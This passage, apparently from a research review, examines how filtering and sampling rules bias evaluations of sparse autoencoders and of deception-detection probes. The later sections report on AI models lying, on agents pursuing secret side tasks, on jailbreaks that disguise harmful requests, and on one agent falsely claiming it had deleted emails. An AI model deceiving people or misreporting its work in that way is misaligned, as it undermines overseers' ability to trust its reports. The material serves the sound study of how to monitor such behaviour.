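A latent that fails the filter on a small corpus may pass on a larger one, so he could also measure some of the excluded latents later. On Gemma-3-1B, 38 latents first qualified at 1,536 sequences. Their latent-by-dictionary share was 32.3%, compared with 10.6% for latents that had qualified at 96 sequences. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 18.8% and 8.7%. He concludes that the filter removes the latents for which the choice of token matters most, so his main result is a lower bound. His result probably is a lower bound on the disagreement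 under usual practice. But we don't know whether sharing tokens would fix the disagreement for the excluded latents, because a latent with no common token has no shared-token measurement.

The rule for choosing shared tokens could also make the result look better than it is, since ranking by the lowest activation favours tokens where the dictionaries already agree. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which took every dictionary's strongest tokens, kept those where all six dictionaries fired, and ranked them by average activation. The latent-by-dictionary share was still 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B, but it rose from 2.4% to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. Part of the improvement on the smaller model therefore came from how he chose the shared tokens.

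Measuring dictionaries on the same tokens makes them comparable, but it does not give a latent's average effect over all its firings. In an analysis of Gemma-2-2B on the smallest corpus, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary made up 67.4% of all variation. A token's place in the text, the latent's activation there and the rank of that activation together explained only 0.5% of those differences, so adjusting for these three factors would barely help. The analysis used only tokens from each latent's strongest firings, so it provides little evidence about weak ones.

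### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The choice of passages also affects explanation scores. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score when the evaluator changes the corpus or the examples. A value near 0 means scores for the same latent vary as much as scores for different latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers treat anything under 0.5 as poor.

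| Score | Four corpora, Pythia-160M | Four corpora, Apertus-8B | Five draws, Pythia-160M | Five draws, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Fuzzing | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Simulation | 0.028 | 0.155 | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Purity | 0.122 | 0.110 | −0.010 | −0.078 |

These values are all poor. When the researchers instead reworded the explanation and kept the test passages fixed, the correlation for detection was 0.824 on Pythia and 0.926 on Apertus. The choice of passages therefore affects detection scores much more than the wording of the explanation does.

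Averages can hide this dependence, because a mean detection score may be repeatable even though the list of the most interpretable latents is not. Over the five draws, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus. But the overlap between the top ten latents in different draws was only about twice what chance would give on Pythia, and no better than chance on Apertus. Given the number of latents tested, this means that two top-ten lists shared fewer than one latent on average in both models.

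Part of the reason is that detection scores are coarse. The test has 20 passages, so changing one judgment moves a latent's score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of scores across latents within a draw. Reliability can therefore be low because most latents score about the same, as well as because the test is noisy.

Some averages are unstable. Mean simulation scores on Pythia ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 over the five draws. If the draws were independent for each of the 239 latents, the mean should move by only a few hundredths, so something about each draw must have shifted most latents' scores in the same direction. The explanations don't seem to be the cause. For one latent that fires on algebra, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test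 passages.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret because a latent may be specific to one kind of text. The explanations for one Pythia latent were about bacteria on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia and computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that it represents a broad idea of infection and that each corpus showed one part of it. A low score on code for a latent about legal terms would also reflect the latent itself rather than an error.

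To separate this from noise, van der Ben and colleagues compared the Pile with C4. Both contain general web text, so domain-specific latents should behave similarly on them, but reliability was still poor. The Pile is more mixed than C4, so some real differences may remain. The random draws are stronger evidence of noise, because reliability was low even though they all came from the same corpus.

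### Leaving out special tokens

Leaving out the token that marks the start of a text can hide latents, but including it can let that one token dominate an average. For a released Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël found an explained variance of 0.863 without the first position and −3.5 with it. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation, and negative for a worse one.

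In one test on sequences of 512 tokens, the first position was only 0.2% of the text, but it dominated the total error because its activation vector is extremely large and the SAE reconstructs it badly. For SAEs that never saw the start token in training, excluding it more fairly measures their performance on ordinary text.

Extreme activations can also make an SAE look better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Their SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. If $w$ is its share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is then approximately

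$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything outside that direction. If $w$ is 0.97 and the SAE misses 15% of the rest, it still explains 99.55% of the total. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Dropping the first position fixes this only in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, so an evaluator who follows the usual rule would report a misleading score for that model.

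The same direction distorts ablation rankings. In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan attribute this to latents that together reconstruct the dominant direction, with a different set doing so in each SAE. In the Llama models, these latents fire almost only on the first token of each text, so including or excluding that token may change which latents appear most important.

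## Which concepts and test items do benchmarks with known answers remove?

Some benchmarks check an SAE against known answers, such as which country a city is in or whether a review is positive. They exclude concepts that nobody has labelled, and several also exclude items that the model or a probe gets wrong, but they don't require a latent to fire a minimum number of times. These exclusions favour common concepts and facts that the model represents well, which is reasonable when comparing dictionaries trained on the same model but can mislead when the models differ.

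SAEBench has six such tests, each with its own condition for what counts.

| Test | Concepts covered | Condition for an item to count |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates | The entity is among the 500, and the prompt template among the 90, on which the model is most accurate |
| Feature absorption | The first letters of words | The token contains only English letters, and a probe identifies its first letter |
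| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets | The text belongs to a task with at least 20% positive examples |
| Unlearning | Hazardous biology, plus four unrelated subjects | The model answers the question correctly in every order of the options |
| Spurious correlation removal | Eight pairs of professions or product types | The text also has a label for gender or sentiment |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ten professions or product types | The text belongs to one of the chosen classes |

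Spurious correlation removal tests, for example, whether switching off the latents for gender stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept.

### RAVEL and the facts a model knows best

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) edits one fact about an entity at a time. In one example, the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the evaluator replaces the part of the model's activations that seems to encode the continent with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. One score is the share of such edits after which the model outputs "Asia". The other is the share after which it still outputs "French" for a prompt about the language people in Paris speak. The final score is the average of the two.

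Both scores compare the model's output with the true answer, so the test works only for facts the model knows. If the model names the wrong language for Paris before any edit, an edit that doesn't change the language still counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and prompt templates on which their model, Llama2-7B, was most accurate. They argue that this focuses the test on why models succeed and avoids the complication that methods may have different biases on wrong answers.

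| Entity type | Entities available | Entities kept | Share kept | Model's accuracy on what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 800 | 23% | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 600 | 65% | 94.3% |
| Verb | 986 | 600 | 61% | 95.1% |
| Physical object | 563 | 400 | 71% | 94.3% |
| Occupation | 799 | 400 | 50% | 96.4% |

They also kept only 90 of the 150 city templates, which leaves 13.5% of the possible combinations of city and template.

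SAEBench uses only cities and laureates. Karvonen and colleagues don't specify whether the limit of 500 entities applies to each type or to both together. If it applies to each, the test covers 14% of the cities and 54% of the laureates. If it applies to both together, the test covers 11% of all the entities.

SAEBench also drops five of the original eleven attributes for these two types, mostly the hard ones: latitude, longitude, time zone, award year and birth year. When Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict attributes of unfamiliar entities from Llama2-7B's activations, accuracy averaged 0.79 on the six attributes that SAEBench keeps and 0.22 on the five it drops. Part of that gap arises because the dropped attributes have more possible values (latitude has 122 and gender has four). But all five supervised methods in the original study also struggled to separate latitude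 from longitude. The only other pair they all struggled with, country and language, is still in SAEBench.

### Absorption and the tokens a probe can read

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short". The SAE has a separate latent for "short", whose direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can get the same reconstruction by firing one latent instead of two, which training rewards. The "short" latent is about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much to that direction. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

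To measure it, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each first letter and use its direction as the true direction for that letter. For each token, they compare how much the main latents for the letter contribute along that direction ($M$) with how much other latents contribute ($A$):

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, absorption is 0.75. A token scores zero if the main latents account for the whole letter signal. The benchmark averages over only the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, because Karvonen and colleagues consider it unfair to expect a latent to detect what the probe cannot.

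The probe doesn't depend on the SAE, so all dictionaries for the same layer are tested on the same tokens, but those tokens can differ between layers and between models. The original metric left out later layers entirely because it required the absorbing latent to affect the model's spelling answer. In those layers that effect disappears because the information has already moved to another token. SAEBench dropped this requirement to score every layer.

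The weighting of tokens could matter more than the probe filter. The benchmark counts each token in the vocabulary once, however often it occurs in text. If common words are more likely to have their own latents, the score understates how often absorption occurs in ordinary text. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test tokens make up 80% of running text, and mean absorption is 0.20 on those tokens and 0.02 on the rest. The benchmark would report 0.03, but the average over running text would be 0.16.

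### Sparse probing needs plentiful labels

The 35 probing tasks cover professions in biographies, product types and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages on GitHub, and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. At least 20% of these must be positive examples of the concept, so a concept needs about 1,000 labelled examples to be included. Karvonen and colleagues group classes into sets of up to five so that every class meets the 20% minimum.

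The procedure also favours concepts that run through a whole text, such as its language or topic, over concepts that may affect only a few tokens, such as a chemical mentioned once. It averages each latent's activation over up to 128 tokens, which dilutes the signal from a latent that fires on only one. Karvonen and colleagues also tried using each latent's maximum activation, but chose the average because it gave slightly higher accuracy.

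Gurnee and colleagues also built datasets of facts from Wikidata, a public database, but none of SAEBench's five datasets tests such facts. Scores on the 35 tasks differ little between SAE designs, possibly because most designs can capture concepts this common. If so, rarer concepts might distinguish the designs better.

### Unlearning survives on one dataset

The unlearning test measures whether suppressing certain latents removes dangerous knowledge without harming other knowledge. SAEBench adapts it from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). Both use WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Farrell and colleagues chose biology because their models did worse on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions in the same collection. Karvonen and colleagues considered several other unlearning datasets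 for SAEBench, but Gemma-2-2B did well enough only on WMDP-bio. The score therefore measures the removal of biological knowledge and may not apply to other subjects.

In that dataset, a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which excludes lucky guesses. One of the models Farrell and colleagues used, gemma-2b-it, answered 560 questions correctly in the original order but only 172 in every order.

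A rough calculation suggests that the rule also excludes facts the model knows. If the model knows $K$ answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of success, then

$$K + \frac{1273 - K}{4} = 560$$

which gives a $K$ of about 322. On that assumption, the rule drops about 150 questions, nearly half of those the model knows. These are presumably facts it holds less firmly, and may be easier to suppress. Someone trying to make a model safe would want to remove them too.

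The filter also gives the unedited model a score of 100%, so no edit can raise it. The test therefore misses cases where an edit causes the model to correctly answer a hazardous question that it previously got wrong.

The same rule applies to the questions that check for side effects, which come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Farrell and colleagues chose subjects unrelated to biology and removed those on which the model did poorly, such as abstract algebra. This left 97 questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for the newer gemma-2-2b-it. SAEBench tries 16 settings for each SAE, discards those with an MMLU accuracy of 0.99 or lower, and reports the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. A setting could cause two errors in 300 questions and still pass, but a single error in 97 would disqualify it, so the threshold is stricter for the weaker model.

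### AxBench draws its concepts from a dictionary

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering a model's output. The benchmark starts from short descriptions of concepts. For each concept, a language model writes texts that express it, and the benchmark adds texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense to make the test harder. Detection methods have to separate the two kinds of text, and steering methods have to make the model include the concept while still following instructions and writing fluently.

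The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written labels for SAE latents. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels for Gemma Scope dictionaries. A concept can therefore enter the benchmark only if some latent has a label describing it. The researchers collected at most 16,000 labels per dictionary, about 12% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000.

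Taking test concepts from one dictionary's labels favours that dictionary in principle, because the benchmark leaves out every concept it missed. Suppose two dictionaries each capture 600 of 1,000 important concepts and have 400 in common. If the test concepts come from the first dictionary's labels, the first covers all 600 and the second covers 400, or 67%, although each covers 60% of the full thousand.

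The only dictionaries AxBench tests are those from Gemma Scope, and they did badly even with this advantage. Wu and colleagues measured detection by how often a text with the concept scores above one without it (the AUROC), where guessing gives 0.5. The labelled latents averaged 0.695, while a simple method that takes the difference between the mean activations of the two kinds of text averaged 0.942. The ranking of methods was similar when only about 1% of texts contained the concept.

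The labels explain much of the gap. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training texts, the average rose to 0.917. So the dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the label was attached to a different latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are skewed towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. This is consistent with many of the concepts being tied to particular words, though regularities in machine-written text may also help the classifier.

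Drawing concepts from labels therefore helps a dictionary on coverage but hurts it when the labels are wrong. For detection in AxBench, the harm from wrong labels seems to have been larger than the benefit from coverage. Choosing latents by detection performance didn't improve steering, and the average steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 2. But *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs can steer nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. AxBench's low steering scores are thus better evidence about the published labels than about what the dictionaries contain.

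### A rare attribute in bird photographs

Human labels for images allow a more direct test of rare concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image models and compared the SAEs' latents with 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern. For each attribute, they searched for up to three latents that together fire on the images with that attribute and not on the rest.

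The search failed for purple underparts, which appeared in none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents. Klotz and colleagues attribute the failure to how few of the photographs show purple underparts, which gave the SAE little chance to learn them. This is only one attribute, and a dictionary with more than 256 latents might have captured it.

Rare attributes also score low because Klotz and colleagues measure matches by F1, which depends on how common an attribute is. A latent that fires on every image does not distinguish images with an attribute from those without it, yet it gets an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$ for an attribute present in a share $q$ of images. That is 0.67 for an attribute in half the images and 0.002 for an attribute in one image in a thousand. Chance matches also become more common in larger dictionaries, so the researchers subtract the score of an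 untrained SAE of the same size.

Klotz and colleagues' average includes rare attributes, which a minimum-example rule like SAEBench's would remove, but their second test leaves out most attributes. It uses an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, then checks whether the matched latents respond. They chose the most frequent and confidently labelled attributes for each body part, 43 of the 312 in total, so an attribute as rare as purple underparts is unlikely to qualify.

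A similar test on everyday scenes used an image classifier to screen its items. The researchers generated 9,000 pairs of images, removing one object from the second image in each pair. They flagged a pair if the classifier misjudged whether the object was present in either image, which happened for 72% of pairs. They reviewed all the unflagged pairs but only 1,488 of the flagged ones, so they dropped about 5,000 pairs without checking them. Reviewers accepted 63% of the flagged pairs they saw. In a separate blind check, they rejected 41% of flagged pairs and 33% of unflagged ones, so the classifier's mistakes only weakly predicted whether an edit had failed.

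The final set of 2,534 pairs contains more people than any other object, partly because the classifier detects people easily. Klotz and colleagues reduced this imbalance by reviewing flagged pairs of rare objects first.

### When is it fair to test only what the model knows?

Filtering on a model's accuracy leaves only the facts the model represents well, which are probably also the facts that SAEs capture best. Models learn a fact more easily when it appears often in training data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that dictionaries recover common features first. If so, frequent facts are also more likely to have their own latents, and the average score over known facts would be higher than the average over all facts.

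The usual defence of excluding facts the model hasn't learned is that counting them as failures would confuse gaps in the model with faults in the dictionary. If the model has no representation of a city's language, a latent has nothing to capture, and the missing score is undefined, like a quality-of-life score for a patient who has died.

This defence works for comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, because the filter then keeps the same items for each dictionary. The comparison is fair for facts the model reproduces reliably, but another dictionary might do better on the rest.

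The defence is weaker if a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. A model may encode a city's language but answer wrongly when the prompt format is unfamiliar, or answer correctly in only 20 of 24 orders. A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples. A dictionary could still be scored on the items excluded in these cases, and they may be the ones on which it would do worst. RAVEL's filter keeps a fixed number of entities, so it can exclude even facts that the model always gets right. If a model answers correctly about 2,000 cities, a limit of 500 drops at least three-quarters of them.

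Comparisons across models are the hardest to defend, because each model knows a different set of facts. Suppose a small model knows 300 of 1,000 facts, and a large one knows the same 300 and 500 more. The small model's dictionary scores 0.80 on the 300. The large model's dictionary scores 0.85 on those and 0.65 on the other 500. Both dictionaries score 0.40 on the facts their model doesn't know.

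| Facts in the average | Small model's dictionary | Large model's dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All facts that the model knows | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The 500 facts that the model knows best | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| The 300 facts that both models know | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| All 1,000 facts | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Testing each model on every fact it answers correctly makes the large model's dictionary look worse, because its average includes harder facts. A fixed limit of 500, like RAVEL's, instead exaggerates the large model's lead, because 200 of the small model's 500 facts are ones it gets wrong. Only the average over the facts both models answer correctly compares the two dictionaries on the same material, and it covers just the easiest 300.

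SAEBench's results show that this problem occurs in practice. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, did best at removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the small model's weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling and professions, and base their main comparisons on the larger model. They also found that SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than SAEs trained on the trained model. They warn against comparing the two scores directly, because the test measures changes in probe accuracy and probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

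## How well do probe tests represent behaviour that is rare or hard to elicit?

SAEBench's probing tasks contain at least 20% positive examples. In a deployed model, deliberate deception or sabotage may occur in one transcript out of thousands, and researchers usually have to stage examples to test a probe for it. Medical researchers have worked out how similar problems distort the measured accuracy of tests for disease.

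### Clear cases and unchecked cases

In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many medical tests proved worthless after a promising start. One cause was that early studies covered too narrow a range of patients, such as only the plainly ill and the plainly healthy. A test can separate those groups and still miss early disease, or give false alarms for patients with other illnesses. Researchers now call this *spectrum bias*. Similarly, if a probe detects 95 of 100 blatant lies but only 50 of 100 subtle ones, testing it only on the blatant lies gives a recall of 95%, although its recall over all 200 is 72.5%.

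*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) deals with studies that verify the diagnosis for only some patients. Doctors order more biopsies after a positive test, so patients who tested positive are overrepresented among those with a verified diagnosis. This is called *verification bias*. The same bias would arise if reviewers read every transcript that a probe flags but only a few of the rest.

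| Probe result | Transcripts | Checked by reviewers | Deceptive among those checked | Estimated deceptive in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 490 | 4 | 80 |

Among the checked transcripts, the probe flagged 120 of 124 deceptive ones, an apparent recall of 97%. It also flagged 80 of 566 honest ones, an apparent false-alarm rate of 14%. Begg and Greenes correct both figures by scaling each row up to its full size:

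$$\text{recall} = \frac{P(+)\,P(D \mid +)}{P(+)\,P(D \mid +) + P(-)\,P(D \mid -)}$$

$P(+)$ and $P(-)$ are the shares of transcripts that the probe flags and doesn't flag, and $P(D \mid +)$ and $P(D \mid -)$ are the deceptive shares among the checked transcripts in each row. Finding 4 deceptive transcripts among the 490 checked in the unflagged row implies 80 among all 9,800, so recall is 120/200, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is 80/9,800, or 0.8%.

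The correction assumes that, within each row, reviewers are no more likely to check a deceptive transcript than an honest one. It is also sensitive to small counts. If reviewers had found two deceptive transcripts among the 490, the estimated recall would be 75%, and with six it would be 50%. If they check no unflagged transcripts, positivity fails and the correction has no counts from that group to scale up.

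### Rarity and false alarms

A probe with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate looks excellent on balanced data. Out of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative inputs, it flags 950 positives and 20 negatives, so its precision is 98%. If only one input in a thousand is positive, its precision falls to about 4.5%, because out of 100,000 inputs it flags 95 of the 100 positives and 1,998 of the 99,900 negatives.

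That may still be useful, since a reviewer reads about 22 flagged inputs per real case instead of 1,000. But for half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate must be about one in 1,050. At that rate, a test set with 1,000 negatives would produce about one false alarm, too few to tell whether the probe meets the target. The AUROC does not reveal the problem either, because it measures how well the probe ranks positives above negatives, which does not depend on how rare the positives are.

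### Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks cover subjects such as historical figures, news headlines, grammar, hate speech and types of cancer, and include some that the researchers expected to be hard. The researchers had collected the datasets for other purposes and discarded some, so the tasks' identification numbers run from 5 to 163 with 46 unused.

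They expected SAE probes to help most when good training data was lacking, so they tested several such conditions on Gemma-2-9B. In most tests, they used validation data to pick the best of five conventional methods, then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test AUROC improved. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy or the data has shifted, so in those tests they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

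| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples | Selected for 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
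| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks shows spectrum bias in a single latent. The latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase.

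The study includes rarer positives than SAEBench's own tasks, but its lowest share of positives is 5%, which is fifty times a rate of one in a thousand. At 5%, a test set of 100 examples, the smallest size in the study, would have five positives. The study scores probes by AUROC, so it measures how well they learn from few positives but gives little information about false alarms in use. All the concepts come from labelled datasets, and none concerns a model's own deception.

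The labels can also be wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample from the grammar dataset. On the examples with disputed labels, a single SAE latent matched the vote better than logistic regression did. Scoring against the original labels would have hidden this advantage.

Chanin found this suite the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics he tested, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between repeat runs of the five-latent version. That precision doesn't extend to concepts outside the 113 tasks.

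Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues widened the range of cases for one concept, harmful intent in a user's request. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous question in capitals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from their training data. Probes on about 20 SAE latents could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers left out very long jailbreaks because these slowed their experiments.

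### Where examples of deception come from

Researchers can easily write harmful requests themselves, but the model has to produce the lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a widely copied probe on pairs of prompts that tell a model to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on role-play and on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), one comparison was between deceptive responses and transcripts unrelated to deception. This comparison omits the non-deceptive examples that are hardest to distinguish from deception, such as honest answers to suspicious questions.

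Apollo reported that its probe had a recall of 96% on role-play at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. When they set the threshold from response averages, recall fell to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reported 86.7% in another reproduction.

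Later evaluations take more care to establish that a false answer is really a lie, so they discard responses where this is unclear. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collects honest and dishonest responses, including some from models instructed to lie, models under pressure to avoid helping with harm, and models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, trained probes on it and tested them in several settings. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as failing tools or conflicting orders.

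| Evaluation | How it obtains deceptive responses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Liars' Bench*, instructed lies | Instructions to deceive | Wrong answers to statements that the model also gets wrong otherwise |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | 64 system prompts that encourage lying | Questions that the model gets wrong under a neutral prompt |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | Models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour | Responses whose written reasoning shows no clear sign of the hidden belief; one model that lied too inconsistently |
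| Hollinsworth and colleagues, politics | Chinese models' answers to sensitive questions | Answers that a judge model scores from 10 to 90 out of 100 for falsehood |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hints | Hints that push the model to change an answer | Questions without the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | Models fine-tuned to deny a goal | Lies that a monitor reading the reasoning does not flag, and honest denials that it does |
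| Zhang and colleagues | Pressure during tasks, with no request to lie | Undecided judgments, which they count separately |

These exclusions are reasonable because a wrong answer from a model that doesn't know the right one is a mistake, which a lie detector should ignore. But they also remove intermediate cases. An answer that the judge scores at 60 may be a half-truth, the kind of case that would be hardest for a probe to classify. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) at first left out omissions and exaggerations for a similar reason, since the evaluator often doesn't have access to the full truth. They added both after establishing baselines on outright fabrications.

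The filters that require visible reasoning also cause a form of verification bias. A lie counts only if the model writes down what it believes, so evaluators learn nothing about lies where it doesn't, and the Begg-Greenes correction cannot fill that gap. The filters also favour detectors that read the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues' reasoning-based judge scored a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses) of 0.82 on the trained models. They attribute this score partly to having selected the lies by reading the reasoning, which is the lack of independence that Ransohoff and Feinstein described.

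Coverage can also differ between models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested probes on three further types of lie from *Liars' Bench*, but had data on all three for only one of its four models.

### What happens to performance on less staged data

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt encouraged models to tell with lies that models told after fine-tuning. The table gives median balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.5) and AUROC. "Did you lie?" is their own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers that question. The third detector measures how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated questions, without using activations.

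| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked lies the model had been fine-tuned to tell above honest answers 75% of the time, but its threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary text, no longer separated them. When the researchers instead prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe performed at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain why the "Did you lie?" probe fails, but Apollo's probe seems to fail on this type of lie however it arises.

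Moustafa and colleagues found that the type of lie mattered even more. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity and 0.13 on false denials of hazardous knowledge. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. A probe trained on half of the denial dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the first probe had learned a different pattern.

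A probe that seems to detect lying may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes on responses that stated no answer, and so could not be lies, and the probes still detected whether the instruction was deceptive.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used more varied training data and larger probes that read many layers and tokens, and got much better results on fine-tuned models. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, and one of their probes had a median AUROC of 0.908. The earlier drop was therefore partly due to weak probes. A simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

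They also tested agents instructed to pursue a secret side task, and identified the steps that served it with an AUROC of 0.987. The negatives included steps that an agent took after receiving the secret instruction but before starting the side task. A probe that only recognised the instruction would have flagged those steps too, so the result is better evidence than a comparison with honest agents alone, although the agents were still following instructions.

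*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which trains separate probes for different kinds of deception, covers only conversation and question answering and leaves their use on agents an open question. Zhang and colleagues' tasks come closest to ordinary agent work, because the agent is not asked to lie. In one case, an agent ran out of queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all. The researchers replayed such transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on its activations rather than those of the model that wrote the false report.

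For outright false claims, the AUROC was 0.979, almost as high as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' staged tests. But there were only 37 positive transcripts. Recall was 18.9% when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. The agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and 5% would flag 56%.

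Leaving out runs without a clear judgment can also change the deception rate. GPT-6 Astra was deceptive in 7 of the 405 runs with a clear judgment, or 1.7%. Another 72 runs had no clear judgment, so the rate over all 477 runs could be from 1.5% to 16.6%.

### Can anyone label deception reliably?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need to validate a detector. It focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a response as strategic, an evaluator has to know what the model believes and wants, which the paper says is difficult for three reasons.

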